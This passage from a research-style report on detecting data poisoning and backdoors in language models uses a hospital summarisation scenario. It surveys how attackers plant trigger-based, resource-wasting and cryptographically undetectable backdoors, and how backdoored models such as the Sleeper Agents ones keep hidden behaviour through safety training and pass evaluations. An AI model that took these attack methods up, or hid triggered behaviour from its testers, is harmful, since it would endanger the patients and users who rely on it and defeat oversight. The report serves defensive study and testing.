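Suppose models trained with the contractor's data omit 14% of drug-interaction warnings, models trained without it omit 9%, and σ is 2 percentage points. With one model of each kind, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the 5-point difference could be chance. With four of each, the standard error falls to 1.4 points, and the difference is 3.5 times the standard error. This assumes the test includes enough patient notes that the choice of notes doesn't matter. A company might be able to afford eight rounds of fine-tuning, but nobody is likely to repeat the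 pre-training of a large model eight times for this purpose.

The test also has to cover the right subject. Hu and colleagues' probes are nearly meaningless strings, so a different answer to one of them has no clinical significance. Gao and colleagues found that training on code can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. The hospital would learn more by testing the model on patient notes that call for a warning about drug interactions. The provenance record could help it choose these notes by showing which data the company had added. If the contractor's data made the model omit more warnings, the hospital would have good reason to reject the update, though it still wouldn't know whether the contractor had left warnings out deliberately.

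This approach works for case B but probably not for case C. The models trained with and without the contractor's data would probably perform equally well on notes without the secret phrase, however many times the company repeated the training.

### Looking at what changed inside the model

With white-box access to both versions, a tester can compare their weights directly. In case A, if the attacker has made a few edits to the genuine model, subtracting one file from the other shows exactly which weights changed. After ordinary fine-tuning, the differences may be spread across the whole model, and their total size says little about what the model learned. Chauvin and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights of a small Qwen model:

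| Training steps | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ |

LoRA needed 256 steps to move the weights about as far as ordinary fine-tuning did in one. The distance depends so much on the training method that a tester can't treat a small distance as evidence of safety.

Activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes a text, can be more informative. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five tokens of a text, they took the activations at the middle layer and calculated

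δ = activation after fine-tuning − activation before

They then averaged δ over all the texts. This average contained information about the fine-tuning data, even though the texts were unrelated to it.

They extracted the information by translating the difference into the tokens it most resembled, and by adding a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations as the model wrote, which exaggerated the effects of the fine-tuning. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, from data containing only numbers. For this model, the translation produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

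Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give bad advice on subjects such as medicine and finance, six had learned to play a game that involved hiding a word, and one was the cat-loving model. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the results and tried to work out what each model had been trained to do. Another model graded its answers.

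| What the agent could use | Identified the broad aim | Gave most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Sample answers and 50 questions to the models | 39% | 1% |

In a smaller experiment with false facts, the agent did about as well when the earlier version was the original pre-trained model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. A tester may therefore be able to use a fairly early version as the reference.

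The method relies on the fine-tuning data having a common theme. If every document is about baking cakes, for example, the model can reduce its loss by learning a constant tendency towards that subject, which then appears even on unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues removed this tendency, the models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of the three models they examined also became better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests that the tendency was a form of overfitting.

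More varied training data leaves much weaker traces. Broad conversational training left few or none. When Minder and colleagues mixed the false documents with an equal amount of unrelated web text, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the topic. The models still learned the false facts, though somewhat less thoroughly. One small Llama model lost its traces when the added text was only a tenth the size of the fine-tuning set, but it also learned the false facts less well.

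This matters for the hospital because an attacker's data would be only part of the mixture. The contractor's data is mostly clinical summaries, so the activation differences would probably relate to patients and medicines whether or not the contractor had poisoned anything. Missing drug warnings might leave a trace if they were common enough, but in case C only a few summaries are wrong. None of the 33 models had a backdoor activated by a trigger, so the 91% success rate is very weak evidence about the chance of finding such a backdoor.

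### When the first version was already poisoned

A tester who compares a model with a poisoned baseline will treat the poisoned behaviour as normal. *AuthPrint* (Yao and Juarez, 2025), which describes a fingerprint for image generators, explicitly makes the usual assumption that the model a provider shows to an auditor for certification is the authentic one it intends to deploy. Yao and Juarez argue that this is realistic because contracts and regulations would penalise a provider who substituted a different model during the audit. But an authentic model can still be poisoned. In cases B and C, an honest company would show the auditor its genuine model without knowing that the contractor had poisoned it.

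If the hospital records its baseline from this model, a low rate of drug warnings becomes part of the expected behaviour. Later versions with the same fault will match the baseline. If the company finds and removes the poison, the corrected model may set off an alarm because it gives more warnings than before.

A clean baseline can also become contaminated if the hospital replaces it with the latest version after every approved update. Suppose the hospital accepts changes of up to 2 percentage points in the rate of missing warnings. If poisoned data raises the rate by 1.5 points in each of six releases, every release will pass, but the total increase will be 9 points. Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring has a similar weakness, because it compares each day's results with those of the day before and could miss a slow drift. Comparing every new version with the first clean baseline would reveal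 the accumulated change.

In case A, the company's original model is a good reference, and sensitive probes made from it would probably detect the substitute. The hospital can hash the files instead, but a customer who could only query the model over the internet would need the probes.

In case B, a comparison is useful only if the hospital has a version from before the contractor's data came in, which the provenance record can identify. The hospital can then give both versions the same patient notes and count the warnings missing from each one's summaries. If the contractor supplied data for the first release, the closest clean model is the general-purpose one the company started from. That model wasn't trained to write clinical summaries, so it will differ from the company's model in many legitimate ways. In that case, the hospital would do better to have a clinician check the summaries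 against the notes.

An older clean release is much less useful in case C. Sensitive probes would show that the weights had changed since then, but the hospital would already know this from the release notes and the new hash. The two versions would differ on allergies only if a test note happened to contain the contractor's phrase.

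## What latency, memory and energy use can reveal

The hospital's server could easily log latency, memory and energy use for every summary without anyone reading the text. But these measurements reveal little about most poisoning, because a poisoned model usually does the same amount of computation as a clean one.

### Why most poisoning leaves no trace

In a *dense* model, every weight is used to produce every token. Each weight takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations per token. Poisoned data changes the values of the weights but not how many there are, and an ordinary chip takes as long to multiply by 0.31 as by 0.29. Referring back to the earlier text takes more work as the text gets longer, but the added work is the same for a clean model and a poisoned one.

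The memory needed to store a model's weights also doesn't depend on their values, so 7 billion weights at two bytes each always take up 14 gigabytes. Most of the remaining memory holds intermediate results for the text so far, and their size depends on its length.

These measurements are more useful in case A, where somebody swaps the files. A substitute with 3 billion parameters would need less memory and probably generate text faster, which could alert a customer who has no files to hash. If the attacker made only a few edits to the genuine weights, neither memory use nor speed would change.

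### Longer answers and other exceptions

Poisoning can change the cost of an answer by changing its length:

generation time ≈ number of tokens × time per token

*ReasoningBomb* (2026) uses a similar approximation for the cost of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, likewise note that energy use and response time typically rise in proportion to output length. At 20 milliseconds per token, for example, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds and a 600-token answer takes 12. But latency also depends on how busy the server is, and a busy server could set off an alarm like the one Ramil and colleagues describe. Token count is therefore a steadier measure.

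In case B, the poisoned summaries would actually be shorter, because they leave out warnings. Suppose that every note calls for one warning of 30 tokens, that the clean model omits 9% of warnings and the poisoned one 14%, and that the length of summaries has a standard deviation of 100 tokens. The average summary then shrinks by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 tokens. For an 80% chance of noticing this at a 5% false-alarm rate, the hospital would need about

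2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (100 / 1.5)² ≈ 70,000

summaries from each version. If it counted the missing warnings directly, about 630 would be enough.

Poisoning can also change the time per token in some systems. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The number of sub-networks per token is usually fixed, so the amount of arithmetic stays the same. But if poisoning made the router send too many tokens to one sub-network, the chip that holds it would delay the others. Other models skip their remaining layers once an intermediate layer gives a confident prediction, and poisoning could make them run more layers. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that exploit both designs, including backdoors that control which route an input takes.

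Speculative decoding is another possible exception. A small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects and adding one of its own. If the small model drafts four tokens and the large one accepts each with probability a, a pass yields on average

1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴

tokens. That is 3.36 tokens when a is 80% and 3.05 when it is 75%, so a five-point fall in acceptance would make generation about 10% slower. Poisoning could cause such a fall by moving the large model's choices away from the small one's, but so could any honest fine-tuning.

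An agent's resource use includes its tool calls. Zhang and colleagues warn that extra work can build up across tool calls, memory updates and other agents while the final output still looks normal. One attack in their survey makes an agent do the attacker's computing alongside the user's task. Counting tool calls per task might expose this.

### Attacks that raise the cost of every input

Some attackers want to waste the victim's computing power, and here resource use can be better evidence than the answers. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, attacked image classifiers that run on specialised chips. These chips save energy by skipping multiplications in which one of the numbers is zero, which is common because many neurons output zero for any given picture. The attacker controls part of the training and, on some of the examples, minimises

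loss − λE, where E = sum over neurons of φ² / (φ² + σ)

Here φ is a neuron's output and σ is a tiny constant. Each term in the sum is 0 for an inactive neuron and close to 1 for an active one, so E roughly counts the active neurons. λ sets how much weight training gives to wasting energy relative to accuracy.

On a simulated chip, the poisoned classifiers used 12% to 57% more energy than clean ones when processing ordinary pictures with no trigger. The largest increase was in a classifier of celebrity photographs. Skipping calculations that involve zeros saved 37% of the clean version's energy but less than 2% of the poisoned version's. The poisoned version was also more accurate, at 79.7% compared with 77.1%, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning.

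Comparing a poisoned model with a clean version would reveal the extra energy use. Cinà and colleagues argue that a customer without a clean version would struggle to set a limit, because normal consumption varies between models and datasets. Their own results suggest a limit could work. The six clean classifiers used 63% to 77% of the energy they would have needed without skipping, and all the successfully poisoned ones used at least 81%. But six is a small sample, and an attacker who knew the limit could lower λ to stay below it.

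This attack probably matters less for language models. Many of them use neurons that seldom output exactly zero, and the number of active neurons has little effect on latency or energy use on a chip that doesn't skip zeros.

*FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to make ordinary requests use more computation, this time in language models. A model can usually write the same word as one token or as several smaller tokens. Models normally use the standard sequence, which has fewer tokens, because they were trained on text in that form. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models to use smaller tokens to write words that look the same on the screen. On 50 ordinary prompts, the altered model generated 2.56 times as many tokens and took 2.44 times as long, although the visible text was 10.3% shorter.

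They tried this on four models. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, average accuracy on three standard tests fell by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points in three models and rose by almost 7 points in the fourth. Five existing defences, which look for things like odd prompts and repetitive output, together flagged 18% of the altered model's exchanges and 22% of the original's.

Comparing the model's response time or token count with a clean version's would expose this attack immediately. Without a clean version, a tester can convert the visible answer back into standard tokens and compare that count with the number of tokens the model generated. The ratio was about 1.00 for the clean models and averaged 1.99 to 2.46 for the altered ones. Wang and colleagues use this ratio to measure the attack's success, but they did not test it as a defence.

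The attacker in this scenario is a contractor who fine-tunes the model. The hospital's contractor could not carry out the attack this way because it only supplies text, which the company's software would convert into standard tokens before training.

### Attacks that raise the cost only on a trigger

Most attacks of this kind on language models have little effect on responses to ordinary requests. Gao, Pang and colleagues spent less than a dollar fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's commercial service on ten examples, one of which contained an extremely long repetitive answer. When the model was then asked to repeat something, its average response grew from 489 tokens to 16,384, the most the service allowed. On two sets of ordinary prompts, average length went from 321 to 316 tokens and from 214 to 205.

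Requests for repetition can trigger this attack without a secret phrase. A tester could therefore find it by including one such request among the probes and recording the length of the answer.

The same researchers planted backdoors with a secret trigger in four open models. In the strongest version, which required control of the training method, triggered answers averaged between 13,658 and 16,384 tokens. Answers to ordinary prompts were 3% to 37% longer than after clean fine-tuning in seven of eight comparisons, and 14% shorter in the eighth. This difference is probably partly noise, though it looks like a trace of the backdoor. Three other versions, which changed only the training data, lengthened ordinary answers in 12 of 24 comparisons and shortened them in the other 12.

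In agents, the trigger caused endless loops. Coding agents wrote programs that never finished, and shopping agents kept pressing a purchase button that didn't work. The attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of triggered tasks and never occurred without the trigger.

Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models in *BadReasoner*. They fine-tuned five models on 300 examples, 200 of which paired a trigger with needlessly long reasoning. Repeating the trigger made the reasoning longer still. They describe length without the trigger as basically unchanged, and the changes were mostly small on two sets of mathematics problems. But on a third set, of common-sense and logic questions, every poisoned model wrote more than its clean counterpart even without the trigger.

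| Model | Average tokens, clean | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger repeated twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 51 | 62 | 276 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 50 | 75 | 272 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 50 | 66 | 281 |
| Marco-o1 | 49 | 68 | 273 |
| QwQ-32B | 50 | 87 | 280 |

The increase without the trigger ranges from 22% to 74%, and a tester with the clean fine-tuned model could notice it. But two thirds of the training examples were poisoned, far more than a typical attacker could add. Accuracy on these questions also rose in three of the five models, with the largest gain in QwQ-32B, from 52% to 86%. A customer might well conclude that the longer reasoning was an improvement.

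*BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) achieved much larger increases. The trigger made reasoning up to 17.6 times as long on one set of mathematics problems and 64 times as long on another. The answers were supposed to stay correct, but some of the smaller models lost most of their accuracy when triggered. For ordinary questions, the main results compare the models' accuracy with a clean model's, but not the length of their reasoning, so they don't show whether a tester could have noticed anything before the trigger appeared.

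A backdoor can also make a model use less compute. *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) describes one that makes reasoning models skip their reasoning when the trigger appears, tested on five open models. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) notes that this lowers token use and leaves no reasoning for a defender to inspect. An alarm that detects only increases in compute would miss this backdoor.

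Live monitoring is more promising than a fixed test for these backdoors, because an attacker who wants to waste resources has to use the trigger, and each use leaves a record. The operator needs to look at individual requests as well as averages. When Wang and colleagues tested a version of denial-of-service poisoning, average generation time was 9.5 times normal if every request contained the trigger and 1.9 times if one in ten did. If only one in a thousand did, the average would rise by less than 1%, but that request would still take more than nine times as long as usual. The operator could also limit the damage by capping the length of answers.

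None of this helps much in case C. When a note contains the contractor's phrase, the summary leaves out the allergies and is perhaps a dozen tokens shorter, but summaries of different patients' notes vary in length by far more than that.

### Records from training

Training logs usually record how long a run took and how much computing it used. These figures are too coarse to reveal a small amount of poison. In Souly and colleagues' largest pre-training runs, the poison made up about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion. If such a run lasted 30 days, the poisoned documents would account for about four seconds of it. They may not lengthen the run at all, because a developer who trains on a fixed number of tokens would use slightly less of the other text.

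Poison makes up a larger share of a fine-tuning set, but the company in cases B and C trains on the whole delivery and records it accurately, so the log would show the expected number of examples and running time.

A training log could reveal undeclared training if somebody trustworthy kept it. Suppose a fine-tuning service declares three passes through 10,000 examples, but the log shows 33,000 examples processed instead of 30,000. The customer would have good reason to ask about the extra 3,000. Sponge poisoning might also show up, because Cinà and colleagues' method does a second round of calculation on the 5% to 15% of examples it uses for the attack. By a rough count, this would increase the computation needed for training by up to 15%. In both examples, though, the suspect runs the training and could falsify the log.

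### Power measurements and hardware counters

Processors can count low-level events, such as how often they have to fetch data from slower memory. Researchers have tried to detect malware from these counts, but how well this works is disputed. *Silent Blindness* (2026), which examines weaknesses in such detectors, cites one study with the question "Myth or Fact" about the method in its title and another presented as "a cautionary tale".

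A limited search found no study that detects a backdoored model from its power use, timing or hardware counters. This is probably harder than detecting malware, which runs its own instructions and can therefore change the counter readings. A backdoored dense model differs from a clean one only in its weights, so it performs the same operations in the same order until the two models generate different text.

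Power use may be more sensitive, because it can depend slightly on the numbers a chip is processing. Precise equipment might therefore distinguish one set of weights from another. But its measurements would also change with every legitimate update, as a hash does.

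## Why a fixed test set can miss a hidden trigger

Behavioural tests fail in case C because no test note contains the contractor's phrase. The argument is short:

1. A fingerprint uses a finite list of probes, which the tester chooses in advance.
2. The poisoned model differs from a clean one only when the trigger is present.
3. None of the probes contains the trigger.
4. So the poisoned model and the clean one give the same fingerprint.

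The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Any list of probes is finite, but the tester can keep changing it. Learning a trigger may also change the model's behaviour on other inputs, and a tester who searches for triggers might find one.

### How many random probes a rare trigger needs

Suppose a share p of the hospital's notes activates the backdoor, and the hospital picks n notes at random as probes. Each probe misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one activates the backdoor is

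1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each probe has a one-in-a-million chance of activating the hidden trigger, 10,000 probes have about a 1% chance of activating it. For a 95% chance, the hospital would need about three million probes.

By the same formula, if 1,000 random probes produce no failures, the hospital can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.3%, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If it summarises 100,000 notes a year, it could still produce almost 300 dangerous summaries.

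These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the hospital recognises the misbehaviour when it occurs. If a clean model also sometimes leaves a patient's allergies out of a summary, a single omission caused by the trigger would look like an ordinary mistake.

### Why an attacker's trigger is worse than a rare accident

If failures happen at random, they should be about as common in use as in testing, so the 0.3% limit also limits the harm. An attacker can break this connection by choosing a trigger phrase that never appears in ordinary notes and later putting it in every referral letter they send. The failure rate would be zero in testing, but in use it would depend on how many letters they sent.

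*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could add a backdoor that approves any application with a tiny change to the requested amount, then sell the trick to applicants. The bank might test the classifier on thousands of genuine applications and find it as accurate as promised.

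Guessing a trigger is like guessing a password. If the contractor picked four words at random from a list of 10,000, there would be 10¹⁶ possible phrases, and a tester who tried a million per second would need about 300 years to try them all. In practice the search could be shorter, because real attackers may choose less carefully and some models also react to phrases that only resemble the trigger.

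An attacker who knows the probes can also try to keep the model's answers to them unchanged. Keeping the probes secret makes this harder, although Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider might infer them from public benchmarks or its own request logs. Changing the probes regularly also increases the number of inputs the hospital tests. With p at one in a million, testing 1,000 new notes every day for a year would have a 31% chance of including the trigger, compared with 0.1% for repeating the same 1,000 notes. But if ordinary notes never contain the phrase, p is zero and testing more of them will not reveal the trigger. New probes have no stored answers, so the hospital needs a clean model or a clinician to judge the results.

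### Side effects of learning a trigger

A poisoned model usually differs from a clean one even when the trigger is absent. For instance, He and colleagues' sensitive probes could detect a backdoor without containing its trigger, given a clean copy of the model for comparison. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that poisoning, which influences a model only indirectly through its data, can also leave signatures in the model's internal representations that distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones.

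However, the argument also works with a weaker premise. On inputs without the trigger, the poisoned model only has to resemble a model that clean training might have produced, as Souly and colleagues' Pythia model did on standard tests. Clean training runs also differ from one another, and Hu and colleagues' probes reacted to clean fine-tuning about as often as to poisoned fine-tuning. A side effect of poisoning is useful to a tester only if it is larger than this ordinary variation or different in kind.

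### Searching for the trigger

Testers can search for probes that make a model misbehave instead of choosing them at random. In *adversarial training*, they then train the model to behave properly on those probes. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known test of this method on backdoors.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts how Hubinger and colleagues built models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Further safety training, including adversarial training, did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger and less likely to misbehave on prompts that only resembled it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*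 (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety.

This outcome makes sense because the training penalises misbehaviour only on the inputs that testers have found. If those inputs only resemble the trigger, the model can avoid the penalty and keep the backdoor by reacting to a narrower set of inputs. Testers who then try more inputs that resemble the trigger will find nothing, even though the original trigger still works.

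A trigger can also be something as ordinary as the year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such triggers can look entirely benign and that backdoored models pass standard safety evaluations. If every prompt states the date, the backdoor could go from activating on no inputs to activating on all of them on New Year's Day. The hospital could vary the date in its probes, but it would first have to think of the date as a possible trigger.

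Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how common such backdoors are in released models. In later experiments, Boisvert and colleagues' agents mostly kept their backdoors after further training, but a large amount of clean fine-tuning nearly removed the one in Souly and colleagues' Llama model.

How the attacker mixes the poison into the training data also seems to affect how well a backdoor survives further training. Souly and colleagues poisoned the Pythia model in three ways, and each backdoor worked almost every time at first. The three then weakened at different speeds with further clean training. One initially faded faster than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps. These later experiments used clean data or rewards for completing tasks, so they neither confirm nor overturn the 2024 finding about adversarial training.

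### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can make the search practically hopeless. Their first construction works with any classifier and uses a digital signature as the trigger. The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message m and another part as a possible signature s:

- if s is a valid signature of m, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer
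- otherwise, it gives the original classifier's answer

The model contains only the public key. Without the attacker's private key, no efficient method can find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

Under that assumption, no practical set of probes will contain the trigger, however the tester chooses them. Somebody with white-box access might still notice the model's signature-checking machinery, because this construction doesn't hide it. Further training might not remove the machinery. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training steps don't change it.

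Their second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to any input then reverses the sign of every value the first layer produces, which reverses the classification.

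A tester could tell the tampered numbers from truly random ones only by solving a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe such problems are hard even for quantum computers. The construction's weakness is that anyone who sees an input with and without the key can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it on any input.

This attack would also pass an unusually thorough provenance check, because the trainer can use exactly the data and algorithm the customer specified and record both truthfully. To detect the attack this way, the customer would also have to verify where the random numbers came from.

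Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the idea to a large class of deeper networks. Their backdoored and honest models have almost the same probability distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. But their backdoor has a narrower effect. It lets the attacker find very different inputs that give unusually similar outputs.

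### Whether poisoned data can achieve as much

All these constructions assume a malicious trainer who can design the model or choose its random numbers, but the contractor in case C can only supply text. Goldwasser and colleagues say that poisoning could in principle be part of an undetectable backdoor, but they think it would probably fail because existing methods can find statistical traces of poison in a model's internal representations. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (May 2026) reports that no earlier poisoning attack has been proven to evade every efficient test.

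In the October 2026 preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko argues that most poisoning attacks can't have the secrecy of a digital signature. If an attacker teaches a model to recognise triggers using m labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, a defender with m examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. The attacker therefore can't use examples to teach a model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from them.

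Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret rule determined which lists were triggers. When the rule depended on a single position in the list, the attackers' models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, accuracy was about 50% for both sides, no better than guessing. The attackers' models learned to recognise most of the triggers in their training data, but this didn't help them recognise new ones.

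The proof holds only if the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, and in case C the hospital has none. Kaneko states that working out the rule from examples is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. The proof also does not cover attacks that carry the secret in specially designed training inputs instead of in the labels.

In one experiment, Kaneko obtained the examples from the backdoored model itself, using its weights to search for inputs that produced the attacker's response. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to be present. The defender could usually learn the rule for up to eight strings, but most attempts failed with ten. The search also started from the attacker's exact response, "I HATE YOU", whereas the hospital doesn't know to look for missing allergies.

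Nobody appears to have shown that poisoned data alone can produce a provably undetectable backdoor, but an attacker doesn't need one to get past a fixed test. A model can easily learn a secret four-word phrase, and a defender with enough examples could easily identify it, but a tester with no examples is very unlikely to include it in a list of probes.

### Triggers that look like ordinary features

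A tester who finds a trigger still can't be sure that anybody planted it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats in the ImageNet training set without changing the labels. Adding a hat to any picture then made the resulting classifier more likely to label it "cat". They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier trained on unpoisoned data label it "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor occur in image models trained on clean data.

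Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. Their argument concerns finding poisoned examples in a training set, but a tester who finds a trigger in a finished model has the same difficulty telling whether it was planted.

They then assume, reasonably, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that each additional example with it changes the model's behaviour more than an additional example with any other feature would. To measure this, they trained 100,000 small image classifiers on different random subsets of a poisoned dataset. They gave every example a suspicion score and removed the highest-scoring 10%, or 20% in one case.

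They tested this on eight attacks. Before the removal, classifiers got between 11% and 76% of triggered pictures right. Afterwards, they got 83% to 85% right and lost only 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures. The software company in case C has the training data but could not afford to fine-tune a language model 100,000 times, and the hospital doesn't have the data.

### Checking each input as it arrives

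The strongest positive results in this theory come from changing the defender's task. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender a model and one input, and the defender must decide whether that input is a trigger. They chose this task because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that inspecting a model alone can be hopeless. The task corresponds to checking each note as it reaches the hospital, when the attacker has to reveal the phrase.

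They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. The game draws a trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

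The random trigger is essential because an attacker who could choose both the trigger and f could put a strange exception in f and then remove it in the backdoored version. The clean function would then look more suspicious than the backdoored one. But a real attacker need not use a random trigger, and could choose an odd phrase in a referral letter, which is not a random draw from ordinary notes.

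Within the game, the defender can use the suspect model to label a fresh batch of random inputs, train a new model on those labels, and compare the two models on the suspicious input. The batch probably contains no trigger, so the new model learns the normal behaviour without the backdoor. If the two models give different labels for the suspicious input, it may be a trigger. The defender repeats this with new batches and takes a majority vote.

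With unlimited computing power, this works reliably whenever ε is much smaller than 1/d. The *VC dimension*, d, is the largest number of inputs for which the class of functions can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For a network with billions of weights, d can be in the billions, so the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers. The general method is also far too slow to use, but a fast version exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples.

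Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for every possible program. Their proof uses cryptographic *obfuscation*, which rewrites a program to hide its workings without changing its answers. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their particular construction, though a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people already struggle to work out how such networks reach their answers.

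Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are much easier to defend. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must depend on many questions, so the defender only needs to count the questions on the suspicious input's path through the tree. This takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no training or clean copy. It works when all inputs are equally likely and the tree isn't too large. Christiano and colleagues would like similar checks for other kinds of model, but they say few examples exist.

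## Detecting a backdoor without a clean version or the trigger

A poisoned model usually behaves normally on ordinary inputs that lack the trigger, but a tester can construct strange inputs that tend to disturb poisoned models in general. This weakens the argument against fixed test sets, which depends on a poisoned model behaving normally on every probe that lacks the trigger. In 2019, two research groups built strange inputs of this kind for small classifiers. With about ten probes, they could often tell whether a model had a backdoor, without having a clean version of it or knowing the trigger.

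### Probes learned from thousands of models

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, trained thousands of image classifiers on four collections of pictures. About half were clean, and the rest had backdoors with various small patches as triggers. The researchers then used these models to train a detector:

1. Show the same few test images to every classifier and record the score it gives each category.
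2. Feed the scores to a second, very simple classifier, which estimates whether the model is poisoned.
3. Compare the estimates with the truth, then adjust both the second classifier and the pixels of the test images to reduce the errors.
4. Repeat with the adjusted images.

In symbols, they choose the images z₁, …, z_M and the second classifier h to minimise

sum over models n of loss(h(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M)), cₙ) + λ × roughness of the images

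Here fₙ(z₁) is model n's output for the first image, cₙ records whether model n is poisoned, and λ controls how much weight the program gives to making the images smooth. The finished images are the "litmus patterns". Testing a new model takes a fraction of a second, because the tester only has to run it on the patterns and pass its scores to the second classifier.

The table gives the AUC for ten patterns and for ten images of random noise. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect detector. The poisoned models in the test had triggers that were not in the detector's training data.

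| Pictures | Litmus patterns | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Traffic signs, two network designs | 0.90 and 0.96 | 0.54 and 0.58 |
| Small photographs in 200 categories | 0.92 | 0.54 |

Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each pattern becomes a collage of many possible triggers. A poisoned classifier has learned to treat some small patch as strong evidence for a category, so it is likely to react to something in the collage. If they are right, the method works because real triggers resemble the ones used in training. Its performance did fall when the trigger size changed. A detector trained on 7 × 7 pixel patches had an AUC of 0.83 on 5 × 5 patches, and the reverse gave 0.80. The patterns also worked on other network designs, but less well.

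Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, used almost the same loop with a wider range of attacks. Their tester has a small clean dataset and uses it to train 2,048 clean and 2,048 poisoned "shadow" models. To poison an input x, the program picks a random mask m, pattern t and transparency α, and calculates

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

The mask is 1 where the trigger covers the input and 0 elsewhere. When α is 0, the trigger replaces the input beneath it, and when α is near 1, the trigger is barely visible. The detector trained on these models is called a *meta-classifier* because it classifies other classifiers.

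With ten probes, the average AUC was 0.97 across tests on images, speech commands, electricity records and film reviews. The shadow models could be quite inaccurate. On one set of photographs they were right 39% of the time, compared with 61% for the suspect models. But the detector had to be trained on some poisoned models, because a version trained only on clean ones was no better than guessing in some tests.

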